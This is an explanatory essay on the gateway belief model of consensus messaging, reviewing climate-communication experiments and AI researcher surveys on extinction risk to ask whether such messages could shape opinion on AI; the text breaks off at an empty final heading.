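# Expert-consensus messages about AI extinction risk and the gateway belief model

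## What the gateway belief model says and how it is applied to AI risk

The gateway belief model is a theory from social psychology about what happens when people learn how many experts agree on something. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed it from experiments with the sentence "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening", which is an example of a consensus message. People who worry about advanced AI have a similar-looking statement, that the median AI researcher gives at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. It comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), from the research group AI Impacts and elsewhere, reported the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a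 Public Event* (2026) quotes one version of the survey's question, on which 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The climate consensus message has a fairly clear purpose. *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, advises communicators to convey the consensus because people who know of it are more likely to accept that warming is real and human-caused. Support for climate policy should then follow. The purpose of the AI message is vaguer. Grace and colleagues offer researchers' predictions as one source of evidence among several for anyone trying to judge where AI is going. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is closer to a campaign. In it, researchers, executives and public figures called extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.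 CAIS writes on the statement's web page that it aims to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously.

The numbers in the two sentences measure different things. The 97% is the share of experts who agree on a claim, while the 5% is the median of widely spread probability estimates and doesn't measure agreement. A listener could easily mistake the 5% for the share of researchers who are worried, or could understand it correctly and find it reassuring.

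### The model link by link

The basic intuition is older than the model. Van der Linden (2021), in *The Gateway Belief Model (GBM)*, traces it to a 2002 memo in which political strategist Frank Luntz advised the Bush White House to stress that the scientific debate on warming was still open. Luntz reasoned that public views would change once people thought the science was settled.

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a message about scientific consensus changes support for public action in steps. The message first changes perceived consensus, which is a person's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of the share of climate scientists who agree. That change then affects the person's belief that climate change is happening, their belief that humans cause it, and how much they worry about it. The two beliefs also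 affect worry. All three then affect support for public action, which the researchers measured by asking whether people should be doing more or less about climate change.

*Gateway Belief Model*, from van der Linden's Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab, stresses that every variable in the chain is a change between a first answer and a second. It was already known that people with a high estimate of expert agreement also tend to favour climate policy, which could have many explanations. The model makes the stronger claim that raising the estimate causes the other variables to rise afterwards.

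The word "gateway" adds a stronger claim, which in the 2015 version is that the message affects beliefs only through perceived consensus, and affects support for action only through beliefs and worry. Van der Linden and colleagues tested this on 1,104 Americans, pooling eleven ways of presenting the consensus and comparing them with a control group, and reported that the data fitted the model. Van der Linden has since relaxed the claim a little. In a later replication with about 6,000 Americans, some of the message's effect on support did not pass through the beliefs.

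The evidence is weaker for the middle of the chain. Experimenters randomly assign who sees the message, so they can be confident about its effects, but they do not control how far each person's estimate of the consensus moves. Someone whose estimate jumps by 30 points may simply be agreeable, and so also report more worry and more support a few questions later. Van der Linden himself asks for "causal chain" experiments, which go beyond this kind of statistical inference by testing the links in stages.

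### Why expert agreement might persuade anyone

Most people cannot check the physics of global warming themselves. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) describes expert agreement as a shortcut that condenses a complicated science into one fact. People with no reason to think hard about a message tend to rely on the rule that "consensus implies correctness", and they prefer the combined judgment of several experts to that of one. The rule is sensible when the experts know the subject and have reached their views more or less independently.

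Hearing about a consensus can also change what people think of the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that a consensus message conveys information about the traits of climate scientists as well as about the climate, and examines the effect on the scientists' credibility. A consensus message about AI risk could raise or lower the experts' credibility. A listener who finds the idea of AI causing human extinction absurd might think less of researchers after hearing that they worry about it.

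Communicators can use the shortcut only if people are wrong about what experts think. The consensus gap is the difference between actual expert agreement and the public's estimate of it, and for climate it is large. King's College London reported in *Public hugely underestimate scientific consensus on climate change* (2022) that the average British guess was 65%, about 35 points below the actual figure of 99.9%. That figure comes from a review of published papers; against the more familiar 97%, the British gap would be 32 points. The average guess across the six European countries in the same survey was 68%, according to PERITIA, the EU-funded project behind it. In the United States, an April 2026 survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, reported in *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), found that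 54% of adults knew most scientists think warming is happening, while 25% thought scientists disagreed a lot and 19% did not know enough to say.

Van der Linden argues that a mistaken estimate of this sort is easier to correct than a worldview. Researchers often ask people to guess the figure and then reveal the real one, hoping the surprise will make them want to be accurate. Bobby Duffy, who directed the King's institute that ran the European survey, was less hopeful. He pointed out that misperceptions can grow out of attitudes people already hold, so correcting them may not change people's beliefs very much. On that account, people's own doubts lead them to guess that scientists are divided, rather than the other way around, and correcting the guess leaves the doubts in place.

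### Indirect effects, and how small they get

An indirect effect is the part of a message's effect on an outcome that passes through an intermediate belief. It equals the product of the effects at each step along the path. In an invented example, a message raises perceived consensus by 15 points. Each point of perceived consensus adds 0.2 points of belief, so belief rises by 3 points. Each point of belief adds 0.3 points of support for policy, so support rises by 15 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.9 points on a 100-point scale.

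The real weights are lower. Van der Linden and colleagues estimated these in 2015:

| Link | Points gained per one-point rise |
|---|---|
| Perceived consensus → belief that climate change is happening | 0.12 |
| Perceived consensus → belief that humans cause it | 0.15 |
| Perceived consensus → worry | 0.07 |
| Belief that it is happening → worry | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans cause it → worry | 0.13 |
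| Belief that it is happening → support for action | 0.08 |
| Belief that humans cause it → support for action | 0.08 |
| Worry → support for action | 0.19 |

The messages raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points. Adding up every path in the table gives a rise of about 1.5 points in the belief that climate change is happening, 1.9 in the belief that humans cause it and 1.3 in worry. Support for action then rises by 1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.3 × 0.19, or roughly half a point.

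Van der Linden accepts that effects shrink along the chain and says the theory predicts this. Critics prefer to look at the total effect, which is the difference in support between people who saw the message and people who did not, and several studies have not found one. For example, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found small effects on beliefs and worry but no direct effect on support for action. Van der Linden replies that the message does not mention policy, so researchers who look only at support will miss its effects on the earlier steps in the chain.

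He has a point about the statistics. Suppose people's answers on policy support have a standard deviation of 25 points (another invented figure). An experiment with 500 people in each group would then measure the difference with a standard error of about 1.6 points, too imprecise to reliably detect a true effect of 0.9 points. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 12,000 people per group, or 24,000 in total, though fewer if the researchers also measured support beforehand. But a campaigner gets only the total effect, and one this small offers little reassurance.

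### Who has proposed using it for AI

Nobody seems to have proposed in print that campaigners apply the gateway belief model to AI extinction risk. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab lists vaccines, genetically modified food and Brexit among the model's uses outside climate. It says it is interested in new domains but does not name AI.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the model to AI, with hope in place of the climate model's worry. In its two preregistered experiments, consensus messages raised perceived consensus, which led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, and through these to more support for AI research. The path through hope was stronger among people who thought scientists could work together effectively, and the path through beliefs was stronger among those who did not. The chain can therefore work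 for AI, but these results don't establish whether it works for alarming claims about AI, since good news about a technology is much easier to accept.

People in AI safety do borrow from the climate debate, but more loosely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, likens scepticism about AI safety to the climate scepticism that delayed policy. *Messages, frames and messengers* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post by a climate communications worker, proposes an AI counterpart to Climate Outreach, a British charity that researches audiences and trains messengers whom those audiences trust. The plan does not include consensus messages. Another climate communicator argues in *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026) that "97% of scientists agree" was among the climate movement's mistakes, because it did little to connect warming with people's daily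 lives. This is the judgment of someone who spent years working on climate, and the essay cites no experiment for it.

Others think the field has to reach agreement first, which would make a consensus message about AI extinction risk premature. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds no working mechanism for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy and wants NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to create one, using lessons from the UN's climate panel. Ajeya Cotra, writing in 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks the field is far from a "bulletproof consensus" on anything, though she sees a chance of building one in time to support serious technical standards.

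### What would have to hold for AI

The climate finding carries over to AI extinction risk only if five things are true together.

1. AI experts agree on a claim. Here there is an awkward trade-off. Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on minimising AI's risks deserves higher priority, and about 77% of the 111 experts in Field's much smaller survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both claims are mild. On the starker question of who gives at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, the share in the 2023 ESPAI was between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question, and telling people that about half of experts hold a view may well persuade them that the experts are split. Van der Linden notes how little research exists on messages that report low agreement.

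2. The public underestimates that agreement. If people already think most AI researchers are worried, an accurate message has nothing to correct, and it might even calm them. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave extinction or similar disempowerment an average chance of 50.5% before the event began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. These were people who had chosen to attend, so they say little about the general public, but quoting the researchers' median of 5% to them would pull the wrong way for a campaigner.

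3. The message corrects the estimate. This is the best-supported link for climate, at least when people see the message on its own. In the 2017 inoculation experiment, a petition from supposed dissenting scientists cancelled the message's effect on perceived consensus entirely. That petition was misleading. An AI message would meet dissent from real and eminent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, and a communicator could not honestly dismiss it as misinformation.

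4. The corrected estimate changes beliefs. People would have to treat AI researchers as authorities on whether AI might end humanity, which is a different thing from knowing how to build it. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill at forecasting. The signatories of the CAIS statement include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and some readers will wonder why people who fear a technology are selling it.

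5. The beliefs change policy support. For climate, the belief that human emissions cause warming points fairly directly at cutting emissions. A person newly convinced that AI could be catastrophic might want a pause, licensing, more money for safety research, or a faster programme at home so that a rival country does not get there first. The researchers in the 2023 ESPAI themselves disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

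## Experiments on telling people what climate scientists agree on

Most of the experiments behind the gateway belief model use variations of one design. Researchers ask people about climate change, show some of them the 97% figure, and ask again. Perceived consensus reliably rises by a lot among people who see the figure. Researchers still disagree about how much else the figure changes.

### The 2015 experiment and its replication

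In the 2015 experiment, van der Linden and colleagues divided an online sample of 1,104 Americans into eleven groups. Ten groups, totaling 989 people, saw the 97% message in different forms, such as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor. The control group of only 115 people saw no message about climate. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100. Among people who saw the 97% message, the average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 67% to almost 80%. The published increases on the other measures were much smaller, at about 4 points each for the beliefs that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, 4.5 for worry, and 1.7 for support for action.

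van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of them in the control group. They took some trouble to hide its purpose. The climate questions sat among others about drunk-driving laws and the Apple Watch, and participants heard (falsely) that they would see a random statement from a large database of media claims. Perceived consensus rose by 16.8 points in the message group and 0.6 in the control group. Support for action, now on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 0.11 and 0.03. The difference of 0.08 equals about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale.

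Psychologists usually express such differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For perceived consensus d was 0.88, and for support it was 0.09. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message had a larger increase in their estimate of the consensus than 81% of the control group. For support the equivalent figure is 54%, where 50% would mean no effect. Before-and-after figures can also mislead without a control group. Worry rose by 0.28 points among people who saw the message, but it also rose by 0.18 among people who didn't, so answering questions about global warming twice seems to worry people slightly.

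### Kahan's objection and the reply

The 2015 paper did not separate its two groups in this way. In 2017 the Yale law professor Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* and pointed out that the published increases in belief, worry and support averaged people who saw the message with people who did not. The table gives his figures for each group, along with the effect sizes from 2019.

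| Outcome | Published rise, 2015 (points) | Extra rise in the message group, Kahan's reanalysis (points) | Effect size d, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 12.7 | 12.8 | 0.88 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.23 |
| Worry | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| Support for action | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.09 |

In the reanalysis, the extra rises in support and in the belief that climate change is happening were not statistically significant. The extra rise in the belief that humans cause climate change was significant, but people answering that question were told to assume that climate change is happening, so someone who denies this could give a higher answer without changing their mind. Kahan concluded that the message had no demonstrated effect on support, so the path analysis had no demonstrated effect to explain.

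He is right that the 2015 experiment did not demonstrate an effect on support, but it did not rule one out either. His figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 4.7 points, which includes both no effect and effects several times larger than the half a point implied by the path model.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, blamed the small control group, and argued that a message can have a real indirect effect even when its total effect is too small to detect. They also pointed to the large replication, whose results they had posted online the year before. Kahan had already dismissed a sixfold increase in sample size as a way of guaranteeing statistical significance. This is his weakest argument. A bigger sample gives a more precise estimate of an effect, whatever its size, and readers can then decide whether 1.3 points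 out of 100 is worth having. The replication establishes that the message does raise support for action by a very small amount, at least until the end of an online survey.

Kahan's objection to the path analysis is harder to answer. In the published model, random assignment connects only to perceived consensus. The later links are correlations between changes across everyone in the sample, whether or not they saw a message. van der Linden and colleagues replied that they had first included arrows from the message to every outcome, and dropped them because they added nothing once perceived consensus was in the model. They take this to mean that the message works only by changing perceived consensus. But if agreeable people raise all their answers together, the model exaggerates the role of perceived consensus and understates any effect the message had in other ways. The replication has the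 same weakness, which its sample size doesn't fix.

Differences between the parties also fit poorly with the chain. In Kahan's reanalysis, the message raised perceived consensus by about 28 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats, relative to the control group, but it raised worry by only about 1 point among Republicans and 5 among Democrats. These numbers are very noisy (the Republicans in the control group, probably a few dozen people, lowered their estimates of the consensus by 10 points for no obvious reason). But the 2019 replication, which had thousands of people in its control group, also found that conservatives' perceived consensus moved more than liberals', while their beliefs, worry and support did not detectably move more. Van der Linden and colleagues do report that the indirect effects were larger among conservatives, by about a hundredth of a standard deviation or less,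 which a direct comparison could easily miss.

Even the large effect on perceived consensus could come from people repeating the number they had just read. After reading that 97% of climate scientists agree, nearly a third of the 2015 message group gave exactly 97% as their own estimate, though they may have believed it. In their reply, van der Linden and colleagues cite an experiment by the communication researcher Graham Dixon in which an unrelated "90" had no effect on people's estimates. That is evidence against the idea that any high number would raise estimates, but people could still have been repeating the message. Follow-up studies cited by Većkalov and colleagues are better evidence against repetition, because they detect the effect on perceived consensus days or weeks later. Changes in personal beliefs may fade. Kahan describes an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which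 people raised their estimate of the probability that humans are causing climate change, but six months later the estimate no longer differed significantly from where it had started.

### Adding a judgement of severity

The 97% message is about whether climate change is happening and what causes it. A message about AI extinction risk is about how bad something might be, so its nearest climate equivalent is a statement that warming is a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues tested such a statement in their 27-country experiment, which recruited 10,527 people through social media and split them into three groups of about 3,500. One group read the 97% message. Another read it together with the statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, a figure from a survey of authors for the UN's climate panel. The control group read neither.

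The crisis statement raised people's estimates of how many experts see a crisis (d = 0.23). But people who read both statements were no more likely to think climate change is a crisis, no more worried and no more supportive of action than people who read only the 97% message. That message had small effects on worry and the two main beliefs, with d between 0.05 and 0.10. It also slightly raised the belief that climate change is a crisis (d = 0.06), though the researchers had not planned that test in advance.

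Većkalov and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that participants already guessed, on average, that 84% of experts see a crisis, which left little to correct, and the German average was slightly above the true figure of 88%. The other is that 88% may not be high enough to convince people, perhaps especially when they have just read 97%. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since nobody saw the crisis statement by itself. If the small gap was the problem, a severe message about AI might still work on a public that badly underestimates researchers' concern. But the prospects are poor if 88% was too low, because no comparably severe statement in the surveys of AI researchers described so far comes near that level of agreement.

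### What people conclude about the scientists

Near-unanimity among scientists can mean that skilled researchers have converged on the truth, or that biased researchers are sticking together. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Reed Orchinik and colleagues studied how people choose between these interpretations. They showed Americans five hypothetical survey results, in which 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. After each result, participants rated how strongly they believed this themselves, and how skilled and how biased they thought the scientists were.

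Among the 847 people who got no other information, each extra point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points. On average, it also made the scientists who agreed seem both more skilled (by 0.15 points) and more biased (by 0.11 points). Changed views of the scientists accounted for about 45% of the effect on belief, compared with 40% and 9% in two further samples.

When the stated level of agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of people lowered their belief in human-caused climate change. Much of that must be noise, since two extra points of agreement should raise belief by only half a point, and people don't answer 100-point scales that precisely. But about a quarter lowered their belief even when the figure rose from 50% to 99%, which is harder to attribute to careless answers. A fall in the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed helped predict who would lower their belief, but demographics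 and general trust in university scientists did not.

Orchinik and colleagues also found that a paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science raised belief by a further 2.4 points. A similar paragraph about AI extinction risk would be harder to write because nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions.

### Partial agreement and apparent dissent

In Orchinik's results, belief rises by 0.24 points for each point of agreement. This suggests that people would believe about 11 points less strongly at 50% agreement than at 97%.

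Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, found no such harm. They told some New Zealand psychology students that 97% of climate scientists agree, others that 63% do (a figure chosen for the experiment), and a control group nothing. Students' average estimate of the consensus rose from 79% to 92% after the higher number and fell from 79% to 67% after the lower one. Their belief in human-caused climate change hardly differed, at 5.47, 5.44 and 5.44 on a 7-point scale. This doesn't show that low numbers are harmless, because the high number didn't visibly raise belief either, and these students may already have made up their minds. Kerr and Wilson report an indirect effect for the 97% message, but it depends on the same kind of correlation that Kahan objected to.

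Other evidence suggests that even modest dissent among scientists reduces support for environmental policies. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, cite an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which information emphasising scientific disagreement, for example 80% agreement rather than 98%, significantly reduced this support.

Logemann and colleagues reanalysed two experiments that used the Oregon petition, the list of supposed dissenting scientists that had cancelled out the effect of the consensus message in the 2017 inoculation experiment. In the smaller one, 207 Americans saw the 97% message, and half of them saw the petition a week later. The petition group ended with a perceived consensus of 83%, compared with 90% for the rest, and was slightly less sure that climate change is happening. The differences in worry and support for action could have been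 due to chance. In the larger experiment, with 755 people, perceived consensus was 63% after the petition and 72% without it, and every other outcome was also lower after the petition, including support for action.

So the model seems to work in reverse, at least in the larger sample. But unlike a percentage, the petition states outright that man-made climate change is not happening, so it could put people off climate action without changing what they think of the consensus.

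### Genetically modified food and nuclear power

Kerr and Wilson had more success with genetically modified food. Their 97% message, again with a figure chosen for the experiment, raised students' estimates of agreement among food scientists from 57% to 87%. Students who saw it also believed more strongly that the food is safe, at 4.37 on a 7-point scale against 4.02 in the control group. The gap between students' initial estimates and the stated figure was larger than for climate, and their initial opinions may have been weaker. In an earlier experiment on the same subject, Dixon's 90% message raised perceived consensus but did not change average beliefs.

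van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12, with similar results for climate and food. This is probably the best guide to what one message can do on a new subject, provided that experts really do agree. Van Stekelenburg has also tried explaining what a scientific consensus is before stating it. According to Newswise's *Understanding Scientific Consensus May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs but Not Climate Change*, this worked for food but was less effective for climate.

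Pooled results for policy support are less settled. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that highlighting the consensus increases support for action on climate change. An earlier meta-analysis, which Većkalov and colleagues cite, found that climate messages in general, including consensus messages, had no effect on support. Results may also vary by country. A large preregistered replication in China, *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), favours using consensus messages to build support, whereas Logemann and colleagues cite two German experiments in which people corrected their estimates but their other attitudes changed little.

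About 65% of American scientists favour expanding nuclear power, which makes it a real example of partial agreement. In a 2026 experiment with 1,634 Americans, people who learned this figure raised their estimates of scientists' support. It is unclear whether they also became more favourable towards nuclear power, because rising estimates were associated with more favourable attitudes in one analysis and less favourable attitudes in another. The experiment also lacked a good comparison group, because the other participants read about support among Democrats or Republicans and nobody was given no figure at all.

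### Backfire among conservatives and sceptics

A message backfires when it moves all or part of its audience away from the position it supports. According to Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, people fit evidence to the values of their group, so news of a consensus could backfire by driving groups further apart.

Two studies that Kahan cites did find backfire. Cook and Lewandowsky found it in 2016 among Americans with strong free-market views, and Bolsen and Druckman in 2017 among politically sophisticated Republicans. Neither finding is very secure. van der Linden and colleagues point out that Cook and Lewandowsky, working with Ecker, failed to reproduce theirs in a larger American sample, and that every partisan group in Bolsen and Druckman's experiment raised its estimate of the consensus. Both results also concern subgroups, and researchers who examine enough subgroups will sometimes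 find backfire in one by chance.

The larger experiments found no backfire. In the 2019 replication, conservatives and people who doubted global warming moved towards the scientific view along with everyone else. Većkalov and colleagues found that people on the right, and people with little trust in climate scientists, corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others. This is mostly because their estimates started lower and had more room to rise. Of two people who both started at 75%, the one on the political left would probably raise their estimate more. Comparisons between groups may also miss people like those in Orchinik's experiment who moved backwards, because no demographic trait reliably identified them.

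A consensus message might also irritate people who feel pushed, a response psychologists call reactance. Ma and colleagues found in 2019 that a consensus message indirectly reduced support for climate policy through reactance. But Rode et al. (2022) note that the message's total effect on policy support in that study is unknown, and that the other studies of reactance did not report effects on climate attitudes. The case for harm through reactance therefore rests on an indirect effect without a known total effect, the kind of evidence Kahan refused to accept in the message's favour.

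## What AI researchers say about extinction, and whom the surveys represent

The main dataset for telling the public what AI researchers think about extinction is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI). AI Impacts reports that it collected the names of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and offered $50 for taking part. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%.

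Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts also randomly assigned each person one of three questions about extinction itself.

| What researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
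|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcomes, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

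It is odd that the median was higher on the question about control (10%) than on the general question (5%), because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But the medians exaggerate the difference between the answers. Researchers tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer at least 10%. That share was 47% on the general question and 51% on the question about control, a difference that could be due to chance. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers.

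AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", and it does not appear to have published them since. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which put the survey's question to 241 AI models, still uses the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. So the best figures are three years old, and it is hard to guess whether newer ones would be higher or lower. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023 researchers moved their forecast of human-level AI thirteen years earlier, yet the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

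### What a 5% median means

The median of 5% is the middle answer, not a share of researchers like the 97% for climate scientists. Half of the researchers said 5% or more, and half said 5% or less. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on researchers thinking there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Such headlines make the median sound like a shared estimate, even though the researchers' answers varied very widely.

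Many individual researchers are also unsure. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. In the same AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers said people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research, a result that critics could raise when a campaigner quotes the median.

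A stronger claim became popular through "The A.I. Dilemma", a 2023 talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology. They said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we cannot control AI. This matches the 2022 ESPAI question about inability to control AI, which had a median answer of 10%. Only 162 people answered it, so "half" had a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The median was again 10% when AI Impacts put the question to 661 people a year later. But Harris and Raskin left out disempowerment, which the question also covered, and they used the question with the highest median. The other 2022 questions about outcomes this bad had medians of 5%.

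### The critics and AI Impacts' replies

A 15% response rate is fairly normal for a survey of this size, but it creates non-response bias if the other 85% of researchers hold different views from those who answered. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, and she suspects that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to have their voices heard. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that the median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part to promote a cause.

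Grace argues that massive bias is unlikely, but a smaller bias could produce a median of 5%. On the question that nearly everyone answered, 58% gave at least 5%. If the true share among all the researchers were only 50%, response rates of 17.3% among those who would give at least 5% and 12.7% among the rest would be enough to raise it to 58%. Response rates do differ this much between groups. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. Their answers were much like everyone else's, which is reassuring, as is the result for people who had barely thought about the subject. The true median could still be somewhat below 5%, but it would take a much stronger bias to bring it close to zero.

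Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them are written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some ask people to assume machines will eventually outperform humans at everything. The question on long-run outcomes does ask people to assume this, but the three direct questions about extinction don't, and the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% was higher on each of those three than on the long-run question. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before any about extinction.

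Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction. This is a better objection, since two people who both answer 5% may be imagining entirely different events, and neither had to defend the number. Grace does not consider the forecasts very reliable herself, but she replies that people have often assumed nobody in AI is worried, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that.

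Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. The FAQ doesn't directly address this. AI Impacts expanded from two venues to six in 2023 and found similar opinions among researchers from the four new ones, but none of those specialises in ethics. FAccT and AIES are small compared with NeurIPS, so including them would probably have changed the median very little. The omission matters more if someone presents the result as the view of everybody who studies AI.

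Other critics point to the surveys' funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so researchers have little reason to please funders, and that much of it is used to pay respondents to reduce bias. AI Impacts has published the questions and anonymised answers, so readers can check the results themselves. The funding is a reason to check carefully, but it isn't evidence of any particular error.

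AI Impacts largely concedes the criticism about disempowerment. The direct questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and nobody knows how researchers divided their estimates between the two. Reporting the result as "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore misquotes it. Grace thinks the share for literal extinction may be low, since some people wrote in other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

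An experiment by Karger and colleagues in 2023 raises doubts about survey estimates of extinction risk. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for extinction probabilities in the form "1 in X". The estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the usual format. A drop that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that someone who means a tiny number would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't. These are decent arguments, but it would be better to test the "1 in X" format on a random subset of respondents in the next ESPAI.

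### Other samples, other questions

Estimates vary much more between groups of respondents than between the ESPAI's question wordings. Grace and colleagues compare their results with a 2022 study by Karger's team, who asked about extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In a survey connected with the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for the risk from AI. That is about 66 times the superforecasters' figure, although the questions were not identical.

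Critics of the ESPAI often prefer a University College London survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in mid-2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the responses analysed. When the team asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use and another 4.0% were about alignment and control.

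Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers that the survey "suggests not", while admitting that the 3% is not the full story. The question can't support that conclusion, because a person can think extinction quite possible and still worry most about something else. For example, only 8.8% named misinformation as their main worry, but 77% chose misinformation and fake news when they could pick several concerns from a list, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The survey is better evidence about researchers' priorities and general outlook. Among respondents, 54% said AI has more benefits than risks and 9% said the reverse, but opponents of developing AI as quickly as possible outnumbered supporters by 40% to 29%.

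In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which makes the 77% weaker evidence of concern. Field also recruited less systematically than AI Impacts did. Besides people who had published machine learning papers, he invited roughly 20 of his LinkedIn connections and the fellows of an AI safety programme, who account for most of the safety researchers in his sample.

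The most alarming recent numbers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, read each other's reasons and can then revise. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. The average for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much, so these are not estimates of extinction risk.

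There are also signs that researchers increasingly want to slow AI development. On 7 November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted, or the new survey may have asked different people a different question. Before putting the new figure in a message, campaigners should find out who ran the survey, how they found the respondents and exactly what they asked.

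### What signatures show

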